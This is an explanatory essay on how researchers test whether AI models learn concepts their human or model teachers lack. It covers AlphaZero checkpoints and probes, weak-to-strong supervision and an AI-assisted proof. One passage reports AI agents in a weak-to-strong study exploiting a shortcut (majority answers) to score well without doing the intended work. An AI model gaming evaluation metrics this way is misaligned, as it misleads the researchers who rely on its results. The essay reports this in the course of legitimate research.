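# Testing whether AI models know concepts beyond their teachers, using training checkpoints and teachability

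## What would it mean for a model to know a concept its teachers lack?

Some AI models now do a task better than the people they learned from, and a few do it better than anyone alive. Such a model may have learned concepts that those people never had. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, want to find these concepts and, where possible, learn them. For example, a model that predicts the course of a disease better than doctors may have learned something about the disease that doctors could use.

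Two kinds of test can help show whether a model has such an idea. One uses saved copies of the model from earlier in its training to see roughly when the idea appeared. The other teaches the idea to a weaker model and checks whether that model improves on problems it has not seen. The most detailed example comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess without seeing a human game, for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters.

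### What counts as a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". They use "knowledge" to mean information that a person or program can use to solve a task, and "unit" to mean that irrelevant detail has been removed. In their example, someone who learned the concept of a beak from a parrot can find the beak on another bird, and the concept doesn't include the parrot's colour. Under this definition, we can test for a concept by teaching it to another person or program and checking whether the learner gets better at the task.

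Without the requirement that a concept be useful, the answer to this section's question is trivially yes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on learning about language models by talking with them, uses a much looser definition, in which a "machine concept" is any property whose value some function of the machine determines. Its examples range from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". By that definition, every network has thousands of concepts that no human has, because nobody ever had a notion of neuron 1383 firing. Under the stricter definition, the neuron's firing counts as a concept only if it carries information that helps with some task.

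The word "unit" is harder to define. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which includes the chess work, gives the example of a bicycle, where the unit could be a piece of curve, a tyre or a whole wheel. Schut says the right unit depends on the task, and accepts some loss of philosophical precision to get a definition that experimenters can use. So a claim that a model has a certain concept is always relative to a task, even when the task isn't stated.

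Schut also distinguishes static concepts, which appear in a single state, from dynamic concepts, which appear only across a sequence of states. For example, a car's being on the highway is a static concept, while its acceleration is dynamic. In chess, the amount of space a player controls is static and a plan is dynamic. The search for new chess ideas covered only dynamic concepts.

### How AlphaZero works

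Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search.

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy, **p**, lists a probability for each possible move. The value, *v*, estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then explores many possible continuations. It favours moves with a high policy probability, moves that have led to high values and moves it has not yet tried often. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it visited each move.

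Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes). AlphaZero plays against itself, each game ends with a result *z*, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy towards the moves the search preferred. (The full formula also penalizes large weights.) AlphaZero's own search is the closest thing to a teacher in this process.

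Silver and colleagues trained the chess version for 700,000 steps and tracked its strength in Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill in chess. Elo ratings turn a difference between two players into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of games that produced them, so a rating from engine matches can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's. Within its own pool, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and it later played a 100-game match without losing a game.

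### Activations, probes, checkpoints and students

AlphaZero's network takes in a position as a set of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers that a layer outputs for one input. Layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, outputs 16,384 activations for every position.

Schut and colleagues look for concepts as directions in the space of these numbers. A concept vector for layer 19 is a list of 16,384 coefficients, most of them ideally zero. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the products gives a score, and a higher score should mean more of the concept. This assumes that the network stores concepts linearly. They call the assumption strong, cite a good deal of evidence for it, and accept that they may miss concepts stored in more complex ways.

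A probe is a small model that reads a concept out of another model's activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) give the example of the bishop pair, which the player to move has if they still hold both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. For any position, a short piece of code outputs 1 if the player has the pair and 0 if not. The experimenters then train a probe to predict that output from the activations in a layer of AlphaZero, without changing AlphaZero. If the probe does well on new positions, the layer contains the information. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind show only correlation, so they don't establish whether AlphaZero uses the information to choose moves.

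A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights from one moment in training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and repeated their probes on successive checkpoints. The checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 have the same layers in the same order, but a bishop-pair probe might fail on the earlier one and succeed on the later one.

A student is the weaker or earlier model that receives the lessons. In the chess study, Schut and colleagues used an old checkpoint as the student, for instance AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. They needed a student that could already play but did not yet have the concept. An untrained network would not work, because chess is too complex to learn from a short course on one idea.

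### Two meanings of "teacher"

The word "teacher" is ambiguous here. It can mean the reference group, the people or models that supposedly lack the concept, or the teaching model, the strong model that supplies the lessons in the test. In the chess study, human experts are the reference group and AlphaZero is the teaching model. When somebody asks whether a model knows something its teachers lack, "teachers" means the reference group.

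The word "teachers" applies only loosely to AlphaZero, which had no human teachers; grandmasters serve only as a standard of comparison. Its ancestor AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, did have human teachers in the ordinary sense. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned from databases of people's games, and that only the later AlphaGo Zero relied on self-play. For a language model, the natural reference group is the people who wrote its training text, so the people it may have surpassed are also the ones who taught it.

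Researchers also have to decide which humans belong to the group. Schut asks whether to compare the model with a random person or an expert, and whether that person should get a few minutes or unlimited time. An idea that is new to a club player may be routine for a world champion. The chess study set a high standard by recruiting grandmasters who were all current or former world champions.

### Machine knowledge, human knowledge and the difference

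What humans and a machine know can be drawn as two overlapping circles, a picture Schut credits to the researcher Been Kim's 2022 keynote talk, *Beyond interpretability*. H is what humans know and M is what the machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. A concept that a model has and its reference group lacks belongs in M−H.

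The description of the circles M and H changed slightly between versions of the chess study. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, called them "representational spaces", while the published version describes them in terms of a vocabulary of concepts, knowledge and the capabilities they enable. The newer wording is safer because a network can represent much that it never uses, and an unused representation would not count as knowledge under the study's own definition.

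M∩H contains many concepts. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the twelve openings that human players choose most often, and played each of them frequently during self-play. It had no human games to copy, so the overlap must come from the game itself. The probes of McGrath and colleagues can only detect concepts in M∩H, because a person has to define a concept, such as the bishop pair or king safety, before anybody can train a probe for it.

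The usual example of M−H is move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent case of knowledge that only the machine had. It is suggestive, but a single move is not a concept in their sense. Nobody can tell from one move whether it came from a reusable idea, or what that idea was, rather than from a long calculation that happened to come out well. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for groups of positions that call for the same idea. Some of what lies in M−H may not have a name, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that people will need new words for it.

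Chess suits the search because human knowledge of the game is unusually well documented. Players have recorded, annotated and argued over games for centuries, and those records give a fair estimate of what humans know.

### Computing power, reasoning and knowledge

A machine can outplay people without having any concept they lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people do not have. They leave computing power aside and, "for simplicity", refer to the other two together as superhuman knowledge.

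That grouping makes M−H wider than the phrase "a concept humans lack" suggests. An idea can qualify even if all its parts are familiar, as long as people do not combine them in that way or in that kind of position. Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles.

In practice, it is hard to set computing power aside when judging what a model knows. It is easier when AlphaZero plays other programs than when it plays people. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 70 million, so AlphaZero did not win by looking at more positions. Its network must have directed the search to better ones. This argument doesn't work for games against people, because no grandmaster examines anything like 80,000 positions a second, and some of AlphaZero's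 advantage over humans may be calculation. Schut suggests that it is more informative to ask whether a human could solve the problem given unlimited time or more information than to ask who wins. If a human could, the machine may only have been faster.

### What checkpoints and teaching each contribute

A network's knowledge changes during training, so we write M<sub>t</sub> for what the machine knows at checkpoint *t*. We date a concept to the first checkpoint at which a stated measure detects it in M<sub>t</sub>. If a student that performed poorly on the concept does better on new examples after lessons, that is evidence that the concept is a usable unit.

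Neither test measures H. A network may learn something late in training that every grandmaster knows, and a student may improve by learning something commonly taught in chess clubs. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their own use of late checkpoints "does not ensure that the concepts are novel to humans". An experimenter has to add a human comparison to draw any conclusion about M−H.

One way to test whether a model knows a concept that humans lack is to check the concept against a record of what humans have done. Another is to have the model try to teach it to people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) connects this second test to an old classification by the computer scientist Donald Michie, in which a weak learner only gets better at prediction with more data, while an "ultra-strong" one can also teach people what it has learned. On this view, the strongest test is whether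 human scientists, once taught, can solve problems they could not solve before. A persuasive explanation is not enough, because a language model can produce a fluent account that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Schut and colleagues made both comparisons. They compared each candidate concept with a collection of grandmaster games, and they gave four grandmasters chess puzzles followed by AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words.

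## Does outperforming the teachers show that a model has a concept they lack?

No. A model can outperform all its teachers by making fewer mistakes or by pooling what different teachers know, and neither requires a concept that the teachers lack.

### Averaging away mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next character in written lists of moves from human games on the chess site Lichess. They did not give the models the rules of chess, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

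Zhang and colleagues trained each model only on games by players rated below a chosen cut-off. The models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, although the first model's rating is given as nearer 1450 in one passage. The model with a cut-off of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 has an expected score of about 93% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from.

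The two successful models did this only at a low temperature. Temperature, written τ, is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. If the model gives option *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the usual rule for sampling at temperature τ is:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As τ approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely option. The chess models got their best results at τ = 0.001.

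Here is a small example, modelled on one in the paper. Two players face a position with one good move, B, and two blunders, A and C. A model learns equally from both players:

| | A (blunder) | B (good) | C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Model at τ = 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model at τ = 0.1 | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Each player finds the good move, B, only 40% of the time, but the model finds it 90% of the time at the lower temperature. This happens because the players make different blunders, so no single blunder is as common as B. The model can do this without understanding why B is good. If both players instead chose the same blunder, A, 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the model would blunder 98% of the time at the same temperature.

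Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature τ = 1 a perfect imitator can't beat its best expert, provided every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example. The imitator's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which can score higher than the best expert.

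Their measurements fit this explanation. For the model with the 1000 cut-off, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with gains above 5 points in some positions. We'd expect this pattern if the lower temperature helps mostly by preventing occasional serious blunders. The researchers suggest that the model with the 1500 cut-off failed because its players' moves were less varied, and they found less variety at higher cut-offs. But they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

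Zhang and colleagues themselves deny that this kind of averaging is evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Pooling what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes three ways a model can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test each one, the researchers trained a language model on short paragraphs in which simulated experts described a made-up world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Because the facts were fictional, the model could not have learned them beforehand.

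Skill denoising is the averaging in the chess example. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

In skill selection, experts know different subjects and write more about the subjects they know. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so most of a model's training text about law comes from people who understand it. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert as little as 1% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. When enough experts wrote mostly about their own areas, the model became almost perfectly accurate. It knew far more than any one expert, but only facts that at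 least one expert knew.

In skill generalization, no single expert can answer the question. For example, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model has to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied phrasing in the training data raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%.

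They also offer a reason why a model might learn to combine facts at all. A model could memorize every two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts and one procedure for chaining them. If models tend towards simpler solutions, chaining should win once

$$|D| \geq |F| + \kappa$$

where |*D*| is the number of two-step training examples, |*F*| is the number of single facts and κ is the extra cost of chaining. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, chaining should have been the simpler solution unless κ was large. The 34% result suggests that the model learned it only partly.

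Of these three, denoising and selection don't need a new concept, because the right answer is already in the data and the model only has to favour it. Generalization comes closest to needing one, since the model reaches a conclusion that no expert held. But that conclusion is a single fact about Glimmerhold, and the experts already used the chaining procedure within their own subjects. A combination of known ideas could count as a new concept under the definition Schut and colleagues use, but only if the model could reuse it on other problems.

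Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", the case that matters most here. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online essay, argues that such discovery might happen. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars without knowing the laws that govern the planets. In the essay's example, an AI has to predict what Brahe will write down next. Training would reward the AI for working out how planets move, even though Brahe never did.

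This is a good argument that imitating people doesn't cap a model at human knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model which predicts well has found the law. The same essay notes that language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A model can fit many orbits with rules of thumb that fail elsewhere, so we can't tell from good predictions alone whether it has learned the law.

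### Learning from a weaker model

Sometimes the teacher is another AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, meaning that they trained it further on this one task. The large model almost always did better than the small model that had supplied its labels. (Papers on this subject call the large model the "student", although it is the more capable of the two.)

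To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the small model to the ceiling that the large model covers with flawed labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. On language tasks, the largest models often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, it was usually about 0.1.

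The large model probably has concepts that the small one lacks. Burns and colleagues argue that the weak labels mainly bring out what the large model learned in its original training. But that training used human text, and the ceiling comes from answers that the experimenters already had. So a high PGR can't show that a model has a concept people lack. It is suggestive evidence that the large model has concepts the small model lacks, but almost no evidence that it has concepts unknown to the people who wrote the training data.

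Even with the small model as the reference group, some of the improvement may have other causes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the small supervisor scored 79.2%. The large model scored 75.1% before training, 82.5% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 86.3% after training on correct answers. Those averages give a PGR of (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46.

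Goel and colleagues then split the test questions by which model answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the large model trained on correct answers was right, the large model trained on weak labels got 71.9% right, which they attribute to elicitation. Where the reverse was true, it got 42.2% right, which they attribute to knowledge passing from the small model to the large one. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, because two training runs of the same model will differ on some questions. Still, the result suggests that the large model outperformed its supervisor partly by adding the supervisor's knowledge to its own, much as the model in the fictional world combined its experts' knowledge.

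Theoretical work describes similar pooling. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a setting where the small model supplies an easy, specialized skill and the large model already has a harder one from its earlier training. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for a simple two-layer network that weak labels can lead the large model to the exact feature a task requires. They assume that earlier training has narrowed the search to a small set of possible features, so the proof doesn't cover a concept learned from scratch.

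Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested when the effect appears by running the experiment on 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and the improvement eventually levelled off. This supports the view that the large model draws on something it learned earlier.

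Yao and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger at checkpoints where a linear probe could read the relevant concept more accurately. But they left the large model's weights unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top. This is very similar to training a probe, so the two measures were likely to rise together, which makes the second finding less informative.

PGR also depends heavily on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on one pair of small models and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. The larger model started with the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference came from how well each method used it.

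The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the large model's knowledge. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise.

### A theorem that nobody had proved

People already knew the right answers in all of these experiments. A proof of a famous open problem is stronger evidence, because nobody had the result before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem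 in maths*).

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checking programs. No human-readable version exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

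The theorem is new, but the proof might not contain a new concept. Claude may have applied known techniques at a length no person could manage, in which case its advantage would be mostly computing power and persistence. Williams estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. According to the essay with the Brahe example, AI mathematics can be described as human techniques applied faster or more consistently, but this is still a real way for students to surpass their teachers.

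The other possibility is that the 17 million lines contain an idea that mathematicians lacked. This is plausible because many very good mathematicians knew the existing techniques and still failed, over more than 160 years. But none of them could try an argument this long, so we can't tell from their failure whether they lacked an idea or the capacity to carry out a huge calculation.

Lean can't settle this, because it only checks that each step follows from earlier ones, whether the step is a deep idea or a routine calculation. Alpöge also took part in the work, so any new idea might have come from him.

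To show that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept, somebody would have to isolate a reusable piece of it, such as a construction or an intermediate result. They would then have to show that this piece helps with other problems and that mathematicians did not already have it. This is easier when people can read the argument. In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the counterexample came with a Lean proof and a paper that Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed. Mathematicians can study that paper for reusable ideas, which they can't yet do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

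## How do checkpoints show when a known concept was learned?

When people can already define a concept, an experimenter can date when a model learned it by applying probes to the model's checkpoints or by looking at how the checkpoints behave. The two methods often give different dates, and both dates depend partly on the experimenter's choices.

### Dating a concept with probes

Dating with probes takes four steps:

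1. Label examples, such as chess positions with and without the bishop pair.
2. Train the probes. Every checkpoint processes the same positions, and the experimenter trains a new probe for each layer of each checkpoint. With 20 layers and 50 checkpoints, that makes 1,000 probes for one concept.
3. Score each probe on held-out examples, which played no part in its training.
4. Choose a threshold and find the first checkpoint that reaches it.

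If *S*(*t*) is the best score from any layer at checkpoint *t*, and θ is the threshold, the date of emergence is:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : S(t) \geq \theta\,\}$$

Here are some invented scores for one concept, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect probe:

| Training step | 0 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

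With a threshold of 0.5, the concept counts as learned at step 32,000, but with a threshold of 0.75, it counts as learned only at step 128,000, even though the network and the probes are the same.

Another option is to date a concept by the steepest rise in its score. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the score rises fastest relative to the logarithm of the training step, then take their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the steepest rise is between steps 16,000 and 32,000, so the date is √(16,000 × 32,000), or about 22,600. This rule avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it also dates concepts that the model barely learns, because any score that rises at all has a steepest rise.

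### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for about 200 human concepts. They took 93 from the program Stockfish 8, which scores positions on things like material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility and king safety. They wrote code for another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human chess. For most numerical concepts, such as mobility, the score was the coefficient of determination:

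$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *c*<sub>m</sub> is the concept's true value in position *m*, *ĉ*<sub>m</sub> is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The researchers similarly rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts so that guessing scores 0.

The same positions from human games were used at every checkpoint, so a score couldn't change just because AlphaZero had started to reach different positions in its own games.

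They plotted the results for each concept as a surface, called a "what–when–where plot", with training steps along one side, layers along the other and the probe's score as the height. In many of these plots, the score stayed low in every layer until about step 32,000 of a million and then rose quickly. Across layers, it usually rose through the first ten or so and then levelled off. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines many simpler concepts, began to rise substantially after step 16,000. Its *r*² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers at step 64,000 and levelled off by step 128,000.

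For some concepts, probes can't usefully show when AlphaZero learned them. A probe can count the pieces from the raw input, before AlphaZero has learned anything. Probes never predicted several concepts about pawns well, possibly because the probes could use only a few activations and information about pawns is spread across the board.

The score for threats rose and later fell as AlphaZero got stronger. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or store the information in a form that a sparse linear probe can't detect. Either explanation is more plausible than AlphaZero having forgotten about threats, so a low score is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

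To study the order in which concepts began to matter, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish concepts at each checkpoint:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

The list **c** holds the six concept scores, **w** holds their weights and *b* is a constant. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. A large weight means AlphaZero's evaluation closely follows that concept. Material gained weight first, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights after 128,000 steps approached the values commonly taught to beginners.

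The date assigned to a concept can depend heavily on the criterion, as the two versions of the study show. The 2021 preprint says that AlphaZero began to use material at step 16,000 and that space, the amount of safe room behind a player's pawns, emerged late. The published version puts both at step 2,000, because it dates each concept to when its weight first differed from zero by a statistically significant amount. It also averages over three training runs, so the criterion may not be the only reason for the change. A weight can be clearly above zero long before it is large, so the same curve could fairly be described as showing that space emerged early or late.

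### Did the probe learn the concept by itself?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its own training examples, even if the network has never learned the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which label.

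Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the small neural network was also very good at memorizing nonsense. If we dated a concept with a probe like that, the date could be much too early. This is a good reason to use simple probes, as the chess study did.

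Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If a model gets better at telling individual words apart during training, the control score may rise, and selectivity could then fall even though the probe predicts the concept as accurately as before. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike real language, because each word has the same label wherever it appears, so a lookup table could solve the task for every word in the training set.

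Probing a network with random weights also helps, because even an untrained network passes on some information from its input. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes for one property of geometric constraints scored between 0.676 and 0.690 on untrained language models and between 0.718 and 0.739 on trained ones. With a threshold of 0.65, that property would count as learned at step 0, before any training.

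McGrath and colleagues compared their chess probes with three baselines: the raw input, a network with random weights, and random targets. The score for random targets was zero everywhere. These comparisons are good evidence that the later rises in the scores came from changes in AlphaZero, but they can't rule out that a probe was detecting something that usually accompanies the concept.

### Dating a concept by what the model does

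A behavioural test records when the model starts to solve problems that require the concept. For example, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network gave all first moves in chess roughly equal probability for about 25,000 training steps. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, it quickly came to favour standard openings. After White's common first move e4, the combined probability of four popular replies rose from 20% to 80%.

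The researchers also had checkpoints play each other and gave the games to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, before he had seen the other results. The checkpoint from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the one from step 16,000, and Kramnik thought the main difference was its grasp of material. At step 64,000 he saw a better understanding of king safety. This order broadly matches the one from the value predictions, although it rests on one expert's judgement.

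Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. To test this, McGrath and colleagues started games from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. The checkpoint from step 64,000 was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from step 32,000 in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. The 22-point difference is small, and they call the evidence circumstantial.

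*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) directly compares probes and behaviour in the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain across the board wins. One important concept is the bridge, in which two pieces can be joined through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

The researchers studied nine such concepts in 21 checkpoints of a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex. They trained probes on 2,500 boards per concept and subtracted the score on boards with shuffled cells. For most concepts, the behavioural tests used 100 positions in which the program would win if it used the concept and lose if it did not.

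Behaviour improved before the probe results did, probably because AlphaZero's search found the winning moves first and the network learned them from the search later. The full system began to pass the tests before the network could pass them alone, which fits this explanation. So to find out when a network learned a concept, we should test its moves without the search.

These behavioural tests have two weaknesses. Blocking an opponent who was about to win would solve every position, so a general habit of blocking might explain some of the improvement. Failures are also hard to interpret. At the end of training, the program still played in "dead" cells, which can't affect the result, in a quarter of the relevant tests, but Lovering and colleagues point out that it had no reason to avoid wasted moves that didn't change who won.

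### Why a concept can be readable before it is used

Language models usually produce text without a search like AlphaZero's, and in them the order can be reversed. Wang and colleagues studied when Pythia-410M, a small language model with public checkpoints, learned subject–verb agreement, the rule that requires "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "the keys to the cabinet is". Their probe read the activations just before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. Their behavioural test checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs.

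The probe's selectivity rose fastest at about step 297, and behaviour improved fastest at about step 1,414. A similar gap appears in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of repeated training runs of Pythia models. By step 1,000, the activations held a good deal of linguistic information, but the models still did poorly on a test of grammatical gender agreement.

Such gaps have a simple explanation. The probe learns from labelled examples and only has to find some combination of activations that predicts the labels. The model's later layers get no such labels, so they have to learn from predicting the next word that this combination is useful. The combination must then outweigh other influences on the output.

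Some information in a model may never have much influence on its output. In the chess study, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which compares the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers. But the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations.

The gap in the agreement experiment may be smaller than it looks. A rule based only on the last word before the verb gets 84.7% of the probe's test questions right, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps, so the probe's early rise in accuracy may partly reflect knowledge about single words. The control task should remove some of this effect, because it assigns random labels to that same last word. The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences, which may not have been equally hard.

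Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the earlier change caused the later one. To test that, researchers can alter when the internal change happens and see whether the timing of the behaviour changes too. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, describes such an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They had noticed that language models suddenly developed internal representations of syntax before their grammar improved. By manipulating when these representations developed, they confirmed that the internal change helped cause the improvement.

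### Sudden jumps and gaps between checkpoints

A concept can seem to appear suddenly because of how the experimenter scores the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that a pass mark can turn steady progress into a jump in score from 0 to 1. Requiring several correct steps in a row has a similar effect. Suppose a chess test requires five correct moves, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance rises steadily from 60% to 90%, the pass rate rises from 8% to 59%.

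The remedy is to also use a more gradual score. Lovering and colleagues did this in Hex by measuring how far the correct move's score was above the average move's score. This measure began to improve before the program passed many tests. The rapid rise in the chess probes is harder to attribute to the scoring method, because *r*² can register partial progress.

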